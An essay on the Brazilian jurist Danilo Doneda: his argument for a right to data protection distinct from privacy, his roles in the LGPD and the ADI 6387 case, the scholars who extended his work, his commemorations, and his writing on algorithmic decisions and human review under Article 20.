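# Danilo Doneda's influence on data protection and AI governance in Brazil

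## Who Doneda was and why he separated data protection from privacy

Danilo Doneda (1970–2022) was a Brazilian jurist who argued that people need a right to the protection of their personal data, separate from the older right to privacy. Data protection means rules on how companies and governments may collect and use information about people, whether or not the information is secret. Brazil had no general data protection law when he began writing about the subject. It passed one in 2018, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (General Data Protection Law, LGPD). The ANPD, which began as the National Data Protection Authority and is now an agency, enforces it. The Constitution has listed data protection as a fundamental right since 2022. Doneda worked on an early draft of the LGPD, argued before the Supreme Court in the case that helped lead to the constitutional change, and in his last year sat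 on the Commission of Jurists that drafted an AI law for the Senate.

Doneda's share of the credit for this is harder to establish than the tributes suggest, partly because many other people worked on the same texts and partly because he openly took many of his ideas from Europe.

### Working life

Doneda came from the southern state of Paraná and earned his law degree at its federal university. In 1996 he joined the graduate programme of the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), where he completed a master's and a doctorate in civil law. His supervisor, Gustavo Tepedino, describes him in *Danilo Doneda, jurista exemplar, o amigo inesquecível* (2023) as a shy man who read widely in several languages and spent six years in Italy. In Rome Doneda studied with Stefano Rodotà, the jurist who then headed the Italian data protection authority. Rodotà let him work in the authority's new library,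 which had not yet opened to the public and had no other users.

He finished the thesis in 2004, before an examining board that included Luiz Edson Fachin, later a Supreme Court justice (Valim, 2022, *Resenha do livro "Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais"*). He published it as a book in 2006, *Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais* ("From privacy to the protection of personal data"), twelve years before Brazil had a statute on the subject. Doneda then went to the Ministry of Justice as a coordinator-general in the consumer secretariat. The secretariat prepared the first draft of what became the LGPD, and the first public consultation on it took place in 2010, according to *Nota de Pesar* (2022), the obituary from Cedis/IDP, the Brasília research centre on law and the internet that he directed. The Chamber of Deputies later chose him for a seat on the first National Data Protection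 Council, which is attached to the ANPD. He died on 4 December 2022, aged 52.

### The argument of the book

Doneda started from existing privacy law. Privacy entered modern law as a right to be let alone, a phrase the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis made famous in 1890. Under this right, each person has a private sphere that others must stay out of. Brazil's 1988 Constitution follows much the same pattern. Item X of its Article 5 protects intimacy and private life, and item XII protects the secrecy of letters, telephone calls and data communications. A lawyer who has only these clauses will ask whether information was secret and whether someone intruded to get it.

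Computers made that question too narrow. Doneda (2011), in *A proteção dos dados pessoais como um direito fundamental*, a short article that restates the book's case, adopted Rodotà's 1973 observation that computers add the power to turn scattered information into organised information. Suppose a supermarket's loyalty card records that a customer has bought sugar-free jam, foot cream and wide-fitting socks over a few months. None of these purchases is secret, since people in the queue saw them, but together they suggest diabetes. If the supermarket sells that guess to a health insurer and the insurer turns the customer away, the customer is harmed even though nobody opened a letter or tapped a phone. The guess may also be wrong, and the customer has no way of learning that it exists.

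In an interview with the journalist Patricia Fachin (2018), Doneda described a shop that knows a customer well enough to pick the right moment to charge more, and a health plan that refuses someone over a genetic condition the person did not know about. He said the risk to people in such cases was less and less a loss of privacy and more a loss of control over parts of their own lives.

The book distinguishes base information from result information. A person hands over base information, knowingly or not, for some purpose. Data mining then produces result information from it, which can serve purposes the person never foresaw. Doneda argued that once a profile is the only part of someone that a bank or shop can see, it assumes in advance how that person will behave, and the person's choices narrow to fit the assumption. This can happen even if the profile is accurate.

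So people need rights over the use of data, including data that anyone could have seen. The model was a 1983 ruling on a census law, in which Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to informational self-determination, a person's power to know and influence how others use information about them. Doneda drew the content of the right from principles that most data protection laws already shared. Nobody may keep a secret database of personal data. The holder must keep to the purpose announced at the time of collection, a rule the supermarket would break. The holder must also guard the data against loss and intrusion. The data must be accurate, and people must be able to see and correct their records.

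Doneda did not think data protection could rely mainly on consent. He used the phrase "myth of consent" for the idea that a person's agreement legitimises any processing at all. Refusing usually means doing without the service, and he told Patricia Fachin that companies write their privacy policies so that nobody will read them. He still accepted consent, but as an authorisation that a person can withdraw at any time rather than as a contractual bargain. The LGPD treats consent the same way.

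He reached the last step, the need for a public authority, by way of history. Following the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, he sorted data protection laws into four generations:

- **Early 1970s.** Legislators, starting with the German state of Hesse in 1970, made large databases subject to official authorisation. The scheme broke down when databases multiplied.
- **Late 1970s.** Laws such as the French one of 1978 let citizens object for themselves. Refusing to hand over data turned out to mean shutting oneself out of ordinary life.
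- **1980s.** Lawmakers tried to involve the person at every stage of processing, in the spirit of the German ruling. Only a minority could bear the cost of using these rights.
- **The laws current when he wrote.** European countries no longer relied on individual choice alone. They put some uses of sensitive data beyond the reach of consent and gave enforcement to independent authorities.

Doneda also had a more everyday reason. He said in the 2018 interview that we feel no pain when someone handles our data, so the state needs some way to inspect what companies do.

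Doneda still linked data protection to privacy. In 2011 he described it as a kind of heir to privacy, and the book borrows Rodotà's definition of privacy as control over one's own information. Even with privacy defined that broadly, a separate right to data protection seems useful, mostly for practical reasons. A court that must find a breach of privacy will tend to look for a secret, so it may not protect a telephone number, which isn't secret. The separation also helps those who want to use data. Doneda insisted that no data protection law is a secrecy law; such laws let data circulate under certain conditions.

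### The objection from secrecy

Many Brazilian lawyers believed that the existing clauses were enough. Tércio Sampaio Ferraz Júnior had given them a careful argument in 1993, based on the grammar of item XII, which protects the secrecy of "correspondence and telegraphic communications, of data and telephone communications". He read this as two pairs, each about ways of communicating, so that "data" names a channel, as "telephone" does. In his view, the Constitution forbids breaking into a transmission. Someone who compiles a file of unflattering judgments about people and sends it privately to a business partner therefore breaches no secrecy, though publishing the file may be defamation. The Supreme Court adopted this reading in a decision by Justice Sepúlveda Pertence, which held that the Constitution does not guarantee the inviolability of data stored on a computer.

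The reading fits the text. It also avoids a result that worried Ferraz Júnior, which is that if data were secret in themselves, a person who honestly came across evidence of a crime could not report it. People still had some remedies under this reading. Item X protected private life, and the Consumer Code of 1990 let consumers see and correct the files that credit bureaus held on them. The 1988 Constitution also created habeas data, an action meant to let citizens find out what public bodies, above all the security organs of the military regime, had on file about them.

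Doneda replied that these remedies leave some harms uncovered. In the supermarket example, Ferraz Júnior's reading permits the shop to pass the customer's file privately to an insurer. Habeas data would hardly help, since the customer must first know that the file exists, then hire a lawyer and prove that the holder has already refused access. Luís Roberto Barroso, who later joined the Supreme Court, had judged the action's value to be essentially symbolic. In *O habeas data no ordenamento brasileiro e a proteção de dados pessoais* (2007), Doneda complained that Brazil had introduced habeas data before any other country and then built nothing on it.

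Doneda conceded that no clause of the Constitution expressly declared a right to data protection. He derived the right from the guarantees of dignity, liberty, equality and private life, read together in light of the risks of automated processing. A judge who kept close to the text could reject this reading, and for some years Supreme Court precedent supported doing so.

### The telephone customers' case

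The question returned to the court during the pandemic. On 17 April 2020 the federal government issued Provisional Measure 954, a decree with the immediate force of law. It ordered telephone companies to give the national statistics office, IBGE, the name, number and address of every customer. IBGE could no longer send interviewers to people's doors and wanted to run its household survey by telephone. The federal bar association and four political parties sued, and the court combined the suits under the number of the first, ADI 6387.

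Furtado and Bezerra (2023), in *A (in)constitucionalidade da Medida Provisória nº 954/2020 no julgamento da ADI 6387*, go through the case filing by filing, and the older way of thinking appears throughout the defence. The government's lawyers argued that transferring data between two holders who are both bound to secrecy does not breach it. IBGE pointed out that names, numbers and addresses used to be listed in the telephone book. The Prosecutor-General, who wanted the measure upheld, added that customer records fell outside item XII.

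Doneda spoke on 6 May for the Brazilian Socialist Party and later published his speech as *Registro da sustentação oral no julgamento da ADI 6389* (Doneda, 2020). He argued that calling every number in a printed telephone book would once have cost a great deal, whereas anyone with a list of mobile numbers can now reach tens of millions of people for very little, and that the number itself has become the login for many services. He also objected that the measure would have handed over the data of more than 140 million people for a survey that needed a little over 200,000 respondents. The measure required a risk assessment only after the transfer, and the government had not yet set up the ANPD to supervise it. He told the justices that governing personal data through privacy and secrecy alone was anachronistic. Data Privacy Brasil (2020), a research association, had made the same point the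 day before in a brief co-signed by the scholar Bruno Bioni.

The court voted ten to one to uphold the suspension that Justice Rosa Weber had ordered in April. Justice Marco Aurélio dissented because he thought Congress should examine the measure first. Mendes and Fonseca (2020), in *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados*, report that Justice Cármen Lúcia said that no data are insignificant today, and that Justice Gilmar Mendes described data protection as an autonomous right. He derived it from human dignity, habeas data, and a guarantee of private life renewed to meet new technical risks, much as Doneda had. Rosa Weber relied more on privacy, the free development of personality, and the LGPD's clause on informational self-determination, which was not yet in force. The ruling was interim, but in a later case on data-sharing within government, Gilmar Mendes's opinion for the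 Supremo Tribunal Federal (2022) treated this ruling, ADI 6387, as the decision that had recognised the autonomous right.

Neither of these two accounts of the votes mentions a justice citing Doneda, though Laura Schertel Mendes worked with him at Cedis and had every reason to notice a citation. Both are summaries, and Mendes and Fonseca wrote from the oral session before the court had published its judgment, so the full opinions may cite him. Similarities between the votes and his speech are weak evidence of his influence. Cármen Lúcia mentioned the old paper telephone directories, but IBGE had raised them before he did, and the line about insignificant data was already in the bar association's petition. Doneda argued before the justices for the result they reached, but it is unclear whether he persuaded any of them.

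On 10 February 2022, Congress added the right to the Constitution through Constitutional Amendment 115. The new item LXXIX of Article 5 guarantees "the right to the protection of personal data, including in digital media", on terms set by ordinary law. Lawyers disagree about how new this was. *LGPD e proporcionalidade* holds that item X had always been a sufficient constitutional basis for the right, for paper files as well as digital ones. Even on that view, the amendment lets people invoke the right without first having to win an argument about the grammar of item XII.

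### Who wrote the LGPD

The LGPD was enacted in August 2018. Most of it took effect in September 2020, and the articles on penalties followed in August 2021. It gives people rights over their data, limits what companies and public bodies may do with that data, and leaves enforcement to the ANPD.

Tepedino calls Doneda the principal author ("principal autor") of the bill that laid the foundations of Brazil's data protection law. OAB-SP's *Nota pública de pesar* (2022), from the São Paulo bar, says he coordinated the draft. Bryant's obituary, *Privacy community mourns death of Danilo Doneda, Brazilian data protection 'trailblazer'*, published by the international association of privacy professionals on whose board he sat, says he helped draft the law, and Cedis/IDP calls him one of its "fathers". These descriptions all come from tributes. In April 2018, before the law passed, Patricia Fachin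 introduced him to her readers more plainly as someone who had worked on bill 5.276 of 2016.

The descriptions are compatible if we distinguish the draft from the statute. Doneda held a senior post in the secretariat that produced the draft, and his former supervisor's claim that he wrote most of it is believable, though so large a share is uncorroborated. The statute took eight years to get from the first consultation to the vote. Bioni and many others joined the debates, and Congress amended the law again in 2019.

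Much of the substance came from outside Brazil. Doneda's slides for a 2010 seminar, *A proteção de dados na Sociedade da Informação* (Doneda, 2010), list as models a set of principles from the US health department in 1973, the Council of Europe's data protection convention, the OECD guidelines and the European Union's directive of 1995. He also acknowledged Brazilian forerunners. The states of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo had passed laws on access to personal data in 1984 and 1987, with elements such as the purpose rule that federal law still lacked when he wrote about them twenty years later. Ruy Rosado de Aguiar, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, had warned in 1995 that databases allowed unified control over a person's activities, often without the person's knowledge. In 2003 Brazil signed a declaration of Ibero-American governments that called data protection a fundamental right.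 Doneda assembled this material into a single argument and brought it into a ministry. Calling him the "principal author" is reasonable for the early draft but too strong for the law.

Claims about his influence on later law, including law on AI, need similar care. There are three kinds of evidence for them. The texts he drafted are the strongest, though it is hard to tell which lines are his when many people worked on a text. Later uses of his work vary in what they prove. Perim (2025), in *Por que voltar a antigas categorias do constitucionalismo democrático*, an article on AI and personal data, cites him for the history of the field, which shows that people still read him but not that they adopted his argument. Cedis/IDP's *Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (2026) shows a more direct influence, because it continues a study of LGPD court cases that he conceived with Laura Schertel Mendes. The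 largest claims come from colleagues' recollections, mostly written by friends in the days and months after his death.

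## The scholars who carried his ideas on, and how he is commemorated

Laura Schertel Mendes, Bruno Bioni and Rafael Zanatta, who were more Doneda's collaborators than his students, each took up part of his argument and changed it. Mendes earned her master's degree at the University of Brasília and her doctorate at Humboldt University in Berlin. Bioni worked with Doneda as an editor. Zanatta wrote his thesis at the University of São Paulo under Ricardo Abramovay, and Doneda sat on the panel that examined the project in 2020, before the final defence.

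Zanatta is also the best source on which scholars drew on whose ideas. In *A proteção coletiva dos dados pessoais no Brasil*, Zanatta (2022) reviews the Brazilian literature and credits Doneda's 2006 book with setting out how data protection differs from privacy and explaining why it isn't enough to treat data as property or to ask only to be left alone. He describes Mendes's first major study, from 2008, as written "in dialogue" with Doneda's thesis. Zanatta dedicated his own thesis to Doneda and calls him a true friend, so he is hardly neutral, but readers can check the books to see whether he describes each author's argument accurately.

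### Mendes and habeas data

The weak point in Doneda's argument was that the Constitution had no clause on data protection when he wrote. Mendes worked on this problem. According to Zanatta, she argued in 2008 that a right to data protection already existed in an early form in the Constitution and the Consumer Code, and that people could exercise it only with the support of an active civil society and an independent public body.

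Doneda had complained that Brazil built nothing on habeas data, the constitutional action that lets people sue to see and correct their files. Mendes's later work used it to support the argument more firmly. In *Habeas data e autodeterminação informativa*, Mendes (2018) called habeas data and informational self-determination "two sides of the same coin". If the Constitution provides this action, it presumably recognises some right that the action enforces. A lawyer who accepts this can cite a clause about data and no longer has to derive everything from dignity and liberty.

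The lawsuit falls well short of the right, though, because habeas data concerns access and correction. The customer whose supermarket sells a guess about diabetes to an insurer wants to stop the sale, and the guess may be correct, leaving nothing to correct. Zanatta adds that the action was narrow in who could bring it and what it covered, and that Brazil never opened it to groups.

The Supreme Court had begun moving in the same direction before Laura Schertel Mendes's article appeared. In a 2015 habeas data case, Justice Marco Aurélio remarked that in 25 years on the court he had never judged such an action on its merits. Justice Gilmar Mendes suggested that the case might revive the action, and spoke of a fundamental right to informational self-determination. He cited habeas data again in 2020, as one source of the right to data protection. Her article appeared between the two rulings,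 so it may have helped him refine the idea, but it was not his source for it.

Mendes also wrote a history of informational self-determination, the German concept that Doneda had taken as his model. *Autodeterminação informativa* (Mendes, 2020) follows the concept from the German courts into the law of other countries, including the LGPD, which lists it among its foundations in Article 2.

Doneda helped to circulate her reading of habeas data, whether or not he fully shared it. *Internet & Regulação* (2021), which he edited with Mendes and Alves, includes her habeas data essay. The next chapter, by Doneda and Guilherme Goulart, deals with the linking of government databases under a 2019 decree.

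### Bioni and the limits of consent

Doneda objected to consent mainly on grounds of power, since people agree because refusing means doing without the service. Bioni's *Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2021), now in its third edition, is about the function and limits of consent. Like Doneda, Bioni traces successive generations of data protection laws, and he finds that consent kept its leading role despite repeated doubts. The shared scheme is weak evidence that Doneda influenced him, since Doneda himself took it from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger.

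Bioni's main addition is evidence about how people behave. He discusses studies from several universities:

- **Stanford and Carnegie Mellon:** the mental models that people bring to privacy choices.
- **Berkeley:** tracking tools that defeat users' attempts to control their information.
- **Pennsylvania:** people who give up their data out of resignation, because they see no real alternative.
- **Bochum:** cookie notices, which went on sidestepping users' choices after the European regulation of 2016 took effect.

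Clearer notices should help people who merely lack information, but people who are resigned will only learn more precisely what they cannot refuse.

Bioni responds first by trying to repair consent, through software that carries a person's preferences from site to site and through a stricter reading of the legal requirement that consent be free, informed and specific. He then argues for limits that hold whatever the person agreed to. Here he relies on the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A shopper expects a supermarket to use purchase records to restock its shelves. The supermarket would break the norms of shopping if it passed a guess about the shopper's health to an insurer, even if the loyalty-card contract allowed it.

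Bioni uses the same idea to address when a company may use a person's data without asking, a question that Doneda's book left largely to future legislation. The LGPD permits this for a "legitimate interest", and Bioni sets out a four-step test for weighing that interest against the person's rights. He concludes that self-determination goes far beyond consent.

Someone has to decide what the norms of a setting are, and companies will have their own view of what customers expect. A regulator who defers to common practice could end up approving whatever most firms already do. Bioni's approach seems stronger than consent alone, but it depends heavily on the judgment of the ANPD and the courts. He also trusts individual choice more than the slogan "beyond consent" suggests. In Zanatta's reading, Bioni shows an ambivalence in data protection, which treats people as highly vulnerable but also tries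 to give them back some control through better-informed decisions.

### Zanatta and collective rights

Zanatta (2023), in the book version of his thesis, calls individual control over data flows an illusion that has failed. In the same passage he places himself in the tradition of Rodotà and Doneda.

His reason is that companies have grown less interested in particular people than in types of people. He imagines a program that combines someone's Instagram filters, the songs they play and their searches for sedatives to place them in a group of people who are probably depressed. If the group also turns out to be more receptive to alcohol advertisements, everyone in it starts to see them. The members have never met and don't know the group exists. None of them is likely to sue, and a ruling for one would leave the practice in place for the rest.

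Environmental and consumer lawyers had been building tools for such cases in Brazilian law since the 1980s. Zanatta uses a classification from the procedural scholar André Roque. Customers who each lost money in a data breach have individual claims of the same kind, which one lawsuit can combine. Customers who want a company to change how it handles all their data share a collective right. When a public authority misuses the data of everyone in a town, the right is diffuse, meaning that it belongs to people who cannot be individually identified. Public prosecutors, public defenders and associations can bring these cases. Zanatta helped the consumer institute Idec prepare its lawsuit to stop emotion recognition on passengers of São Paulo's Yellow Line metro.

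Doneda and Zanatta both noticed that only a minority of people ever use their individual rights. Doneda's remedy was an independent public authority, and Zanatta's main addition to his work is collective lawsuits alongside it. Both also drew on what Rodotà wrote in 1973. Doneda took from it the point that computers organise scattered information, while Zanatta took the argument that a citizen alone cannot contest a powerful data holder and has to act as a member of a group.

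Zanatta himself describes the results so far as mixed. Some lawsuits broadened the courts' understanding of collective harm, while others ended in narrow rulings that treated the disputes as contractual matters, and he warns that a badly framed suit can leave the law worse off. He also finds that the LGPD provides ample procedures for collective action but few rights that a group can claim.

Zanatta's historical chapters affect how much credit Doneda should get. Zanatta argues against what he calls the "meteor effect", the belief that data protection arrived suddenly and recently from Europe. Under the military regime, computer professionals and liberal lawyers fought a plan for a national population register. A 1977 bill would have licensed databases and tied them to stated purposes, and proposals from the 1980s already dealt with automated decisions and profiling. None of these federal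 bills became law. Doneda therefore revived a Brazilian debate as well as bringing in a foreign one. He seems to have come to this view himself, since Zanatta credits his 2020 and 2021 essays with widening the history.

Zanatta also gives a first-hand account of Doneda's influence on him. He says that over lunch in 2019 he, Abramovay and Doneda agreed that the project should start from Brazilian institutions and not simply import theories. At the 2020 examination, he says, Doneda asked how the research could make organisations and the justice system work better. The finished book's long chapters on court cases fit this account. But Doneda was one of several examiners, and it was Mendes who advised Zanatta to concentrate less on how the law enforces these rights and more on what kind of rights they are.

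### The *Tratado* and the memorial books

The treatise *Tratado de proteção de dados pessoais* (Mendes, Doneda and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a joint statement by this circle. Mendes and Doneda coordinated it with the constitutional scholar Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet and the civil lawyer Otavio Luiz Rodrigues Jr., and Bioni was executive coordinator. The second edition closed in September 2022, about ten weeks before Doneda died. Its 39 chapters cover theory and history, the concepts of the LGPD, and particular fields such as health, elections, policing and credit scoring.

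The authors' chapters closely follow their own interests. Doneda wrote the opening history, the chapter on the ANPD and its advisory council, and, with two co-authors, a chapter on scientific research. Mendes co-wrote chapters on the Supreme Court's recognition of the right, on protection beyond consent and on algorithmic discrimination. Bioni wrote about legitimate interest and, with Maria Luciano, about consent, which they treat as a process. Leonardo Roscoe Bessa and Ana Luisa Tarter Nunes covered individual and collective lawsuits. Because these people edited one another's work for years, it is difficult to say who influenced whom, and the others surely influenced Doneda too.

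Two memorial books followed in 2024. The larger is the 952-page volume that Cueva, Tauk and colleagues (2024), in *Direitos Fundamentais e Novas Tecnologias*, organised; Mendes and Doneda's former supervisor Gustavo Tepedino were among the organisers. Of its roughly forty chapters, only four name Doneda in their titles:

| Authors | Subject | Connection to Doneda in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet and Gabrielle Bezerra Sales Sarlet | Data protection as an autonomous fundamental right | His contribution is part of the subject |
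| Maria Regina Rigolon Korkmaz | Human intervention in AI and the protection of personality | She starts from his contributions |
| Karina Nunes Fritz | Digital inheritance and data protection | Tribute |
| Bruno Bioni, Isabela de Araújo Santos and Marcella Queiroz de Castro | Placed with the chapters on AI, algorithms and governance | "Article in honour of Danilo Doneda" |

The Sarlets and Korkmaz write partly about Doneda's ideas. Fritz applies data protection to a question that arises after death and adds a tribute to him. Most of the other chapters cover subjects such as patents, arbitration and virtual assets, and honour him by being part of the book.

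Consumer lawyers produced the other volume, *5 anos de LGPD* (Marques, Martins and colleagues, 2024), which has 32 short chapters and a presentation by Mendes. Many chapters apply the LGPD to a particular market, such as tourism, health plans or bank fraud. Bessa's chapter comes nearest to developing Doneda's central distinction. Bessa borrows the title of the 2006 book for the first section and sorts the LGPD's grounds for using data into three groups: those that rest on consent, those where the legislator has already weighed the interests, and those that leave the weighing to whoever applies the law. Keila Pacheco Ferreira opens with some words of deference and then discusses what Rodotà called the "electronic body".

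Claudia Lima Marques and Fernando Rodrigues Martins wrote a chapter they call a homage to Doneda, also published as a journal article, *A proteção dos dados pessoais, o mundo digital e o pioneirismo* (Marques and Martins, 2024). It is mostly about the pioneering role of the Consumer Code of 1990. That focus suits Doneda, who drafted data protection rules inside the consumer secretariat. It also gives some of the credit for Brazilian data protection to a statute passed sixteen years before his book.

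### Prize, chair and national day

The ANPD created the Danilo Doneda Prize for research articles in 2023. Bruno Marcolini won the 2024 edition with a paper on what a company must do after a security incident. Eduarda Costa Almeida came second with a paper on the right to explanation, and Fernanda Magni Berthier came third with one on reconciling the LGPD with the law on access to public information (ANPD, 2025). Marcolini cites Doneda on the LGPD's unusual breadth, but his subject derives little from Doneda's 2006 argument.

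ANPD's *III Prêmio Danilo Doneda de Artigos Científicos* (2025) opens with a paper by Giovanna Diniz, a law undergraduate, on "dark patterns", screen designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. She cites a survey of 642 subscription sites and apps in which nearly 76% used at least one. One familiar type lets people sign up in seconds but makes them click through a series of confirmations to cancel. Diniz concludes that the ANPD should judge the setting in which a person clicks as well as the click itself, much as Bioni would. Isadora Valadares Assunção took second place with a paper on trade secrets and discriminatory automated decisions, and Giuseppe Grando third with one on identifying children online.

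CGI.br, the committee that guides Brazil's internet governance, and IDP, the Brasília institute that Doneda's research centre belongs to, have also named an academic chair after him.

National Data Protection Day began as a bill from Senator Eduardo Gomes in 2022. He originally wanted the day to be 14 August, the anniversary of the LGPD. Gomes told the Senate that after Doneda's death he and his colleagues moved the date to 17 July, Doneda's birthday. The bill became Law 15.254 at the end of 2025, and Brazil first marked the day in 2026.

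### The Senate session of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, the Senate held a special session to mark the new date. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026), the speakers give Doneda different amounts of credit for the LGPD. Gomes, who chaired the session, called him one of the main supporters of the draft and a collaborator on it. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who had served on the National Data Protection Council, said that Doneda helped write the draft. Bioni called him the great architect of the law.

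Mendes described three legacies. The first was his writing, which she read as tying data protection to self-determination and, through it, to every other fundamental right. The second was a network of researchers and activists in Brazil and beyond, which she said later helped to pass the country's law on children's safety online. The third was his humanism. She also named the values she thought should carry over to newer technology: autonomy, equality and solidarity, and sovereignty, which she defined as self-determination for a whole country. Her example for autonomy was an AI agent that needs a good deal of personal data to organise a birthday party for someone who asks it to.

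Bioni spoke more about the purpose of data protection than about the books. He recalled Doneda's last message, that data governance is a means and never an end in itself, and asked whether Brazil's rules were reducing inequality and violence. He said Doneda used to insist that people are not equally able to protect themselves, with children the least able, and that data protection must not become a right for an elite. Bioni's example was facial recognition at football stadiums, which affects people who will never read a privacy policy.

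Both speakers extended Doneda's concern with the individual to society, Mendes through sovereignty and Bioni through inequality. Each also found in Doneda a theme from their own work. Mendes has written on self-determination for years, and Bioni's organisation campaigns on the issues he listed. This doesn't make either account false, since people who share a cause tend to work together. But sovereignty differs somewhat from the subject of the 2006 book's argument, which was about a person and whoever holds that person's data.

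Nearly all the tributes came from people or institutions with reasons to praise Doneda. Tepedino had supervised him and called him an unforgettable friend in the title of his essay. Cedis/IDP published an obituary of its director, and the international privacy association published one of a member of its board. People this close to him can reliably describe what he said and how he worked, but they are less reliable on how much of a law he wrote or what would have happened without him, and a memorial is not the place to raise disagreements. The officials at the Senate also had their own reasons to praise him, as several used their five minutes to list their agencies' achievements.

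Bioni told the senators that public bodies now misuse the LGPD to withhold information that citizens need to judge public policy, and that Doneda had worked on this conflict long before. Doneda insisted in his published work that no data protection law is a secrecy law, which supports Bioni's recollection, at least on the principle.

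## Automated decisions: from Doneda's writings to the data protection agency

In his 2006 book, Doneda worried about profiles that assume how a person will behave. He returned to the problem in articles with colleagues as banks, employers and public bodies let software act on such profiles. Almada and Maranhão (2023) point out in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* that many automated decisions depend on personal data. The LGPD could therefore cover them before Brazil had any law on AI.

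### Doneda on algorithms

In 2016, Doneda and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida published a short article, *What Is Algorithm Governance?* They described a range of tools, from legislation to purely technical measures, for making algorithms more transparent and the people behind them accountable. They argued that the right tool depends on the kind of algorithm, its setting and its risks. They added that a regulator can sometimes regulate the data an algorithm needs instead of the algorithm itself, which is how data protection law works.

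Two years later, Doneda, Mendes and colleagues (2018) wrote about how algorithms affect people in *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal*. Like the 2006 book, the paper starts from people whom organisations know only through their data. If the data or the algorithm misrepresents someone, that person may lose a job or a loan. Doneda and his colleagues treat this as a loss of autonomy, because the person has fewer choices, and as an injury to personality, because it changes how others see the person and how the person sees themselves. Misrepresentation can also breach equality when people in similar situations get different results.

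They mainly criticise the belief that statistics make decisions objective. An algorithm that learns from prejudiced decisions will repeat them, but cleaner data would not solve everything. They give the example of someone who lives in a poor district and earns more than the neighbours. A credit model that relies heavily on addresses may predict well on average and still treat this person as a bad risk. They call this "injustice by generalisation", a phrase borrowed from the German jurist Gabriele Britz.

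Doneda and his colleagues give two real examples from credit. Schufa, a German credit bureau, lowered the scores of consumers who asked to see their own data, because such people had defaulted more often. German legislators banned the practice in 2009. In the United States, a card company cut a black businessman's limit from $10,800 to $3,800 because he had shopped where people with poor credit histories shopped. They conclude that race had certainly entered the calculation indirectly. That is plausible, but the company's letter shows only that it used his choice of shops. The Schufa case is better evidence for their argument, since Schufa penalised people for using a data protection right.

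The article is less original, and less like Doneda's other work, when it discusses remedies. The authors doubt that giving robots legal personality is the best way to compensate victims, and suggest that insurance might work better. They take most of their list of AI's risks from an earlier paper in *Science Robotics*, as they acknowledge in a note. The four authors, one of whom was a privacy specialist at Facebook, also recommend that companies adopt ethical frameworks to complement the law. But a company can rewrite its own framework at any time, and Doneda's older case for an independent authority seems to address that problem better.

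Doneda and his co-authors admitted in 2018 that they could not say exactly when a human should take part in a decision. He returned to the question with Miriam Wimmer, then a director of the ANPD, in *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas* (Wimmer and Doneda, 2021). The paper opens with a Scottish football club whose automated camera kept mistaking an official's bald head for the ball. Better software can fix that error, but Wimmer and Doneda argue that even an accurate system would still fail in another way, because some decisions call for compassion or for moral judgments on which people disagree. Their examples include prison sentences, the allocation of hospital beds and weapons that choose their own targets. They consider human involvement in such decisions an ethical requirement in itself.

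Some scholars argue that algorithms can decide better than people, because people have biases of their own. Wimmer and Doneda answer that a low error rate does not by itself make a decision legitimate. Their answer is convincing for a prison sentence but weaker for a loan, because a lender mainly wants to predict whether the applicant will repay, and a more accurate prediction can also benefit the applicant.

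In their view, whether a decision needs a human depends on its effect on fundamental rights, the risk of discrimination, whether the result can be undone, and how far the decision depends on values. A lighter form of human involvement may be enough if the system is transparent, the stakes are low, or the person affected can adjust how it works. If the harm is irreversible, a right to review afterwards is of little use, so a person needs to step in earlier.

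### Article 20 and the missing human

Under Article 20 of the LGPD, a person can ask for review of a decision made solely by automated processing of personal data if it affects their interests. These decisions expressly include those that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. European law prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions, whereas Brazilian law permits them and lets the person object. The Brazilian threshold looks lower, since "interests" could cover almost anything, and Wimmer and Doneda ask whether even a trivial interest would count.

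The first paragraph of the article requires the controller (the company or public body responsible for the processing) to provide, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. The controller may withhold commercial and industrial secrets, but if it does, the second paragraph allows the ANPD to audit the processing for discrimination. This power is limited because the ANPD can choose not to use it, and an audit for discrimination might not reveal an ordinary mistake in one applicant's file.

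The original LGPD of August 2018 provided for review of automated decisions by a "natural person", meaning a human being. That December the government removed those words through Provisional Measure 869. Congress tried to restore human review by adding a third paragraph, under which the ANPD would regulate it according to an organisation's nature and size or the volume of its processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in 2019.

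Wimmer and Doneda quote the president's reasons for the veto, which were economic. He argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would disrupt credit-risk analysis, reduce the supply of credit and affect inflation and monetary policy. A lender that refuses thousands of applications a day would indeed have to pay many trained reviewers. But Congress had answered part of this objection by letting the ANPD take size and volume into account. The veto ruled out giving start-ups lighter duties than large banks.

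Wimmer and Doneda also criticise the vetoed paragraph. They observe that its criteria were about businesses and had little to do with protecting the autonomy of the person being judged. A small lender can harm an applicant as much as a large one can. Under Wimmer and Doneda's own criteria, the stakes for the applicant would have been decisive.

Much of the Brazilian debate runs together three things that a person might want:

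| | What the person receives | Is a human necessary? | Position under the LGPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The criteria and procedure behind the decision | No, software can produce it | Article 20 grants it, subject to trade secrets |
| Review | A reconsideration of the decision | Disputed | Article 20 grants it |
| Human review | Reconsideration by a person | Yes | No express right since the deletion and veto |

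Wimmer and Doneda argue that people need an explanation to use the right to review, and that a review is legitimate only if the reviewer can give reasons for its result. If they are right, a company that runs the same data through the same model and sends back the same refusal has not reviewed the decision. This is a sensible reading of the law even without the deleted words. It is much harder to read a general duty of human review into Article 20, because the government removed one such duty and the president vetoed another.

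### A refused loan

Suppose the woman in the poor district applies to a digital bank for a loan, and a model rejects her application within seconds because of her address. To challenge the decision, she would first have to know that she has a case, but the bank may tell her only that it could not approve the application. Data Privacy Brasil (2026) raised this problem with an official guide for users of AI, which assumed that people can tell when a system has refused them credit.

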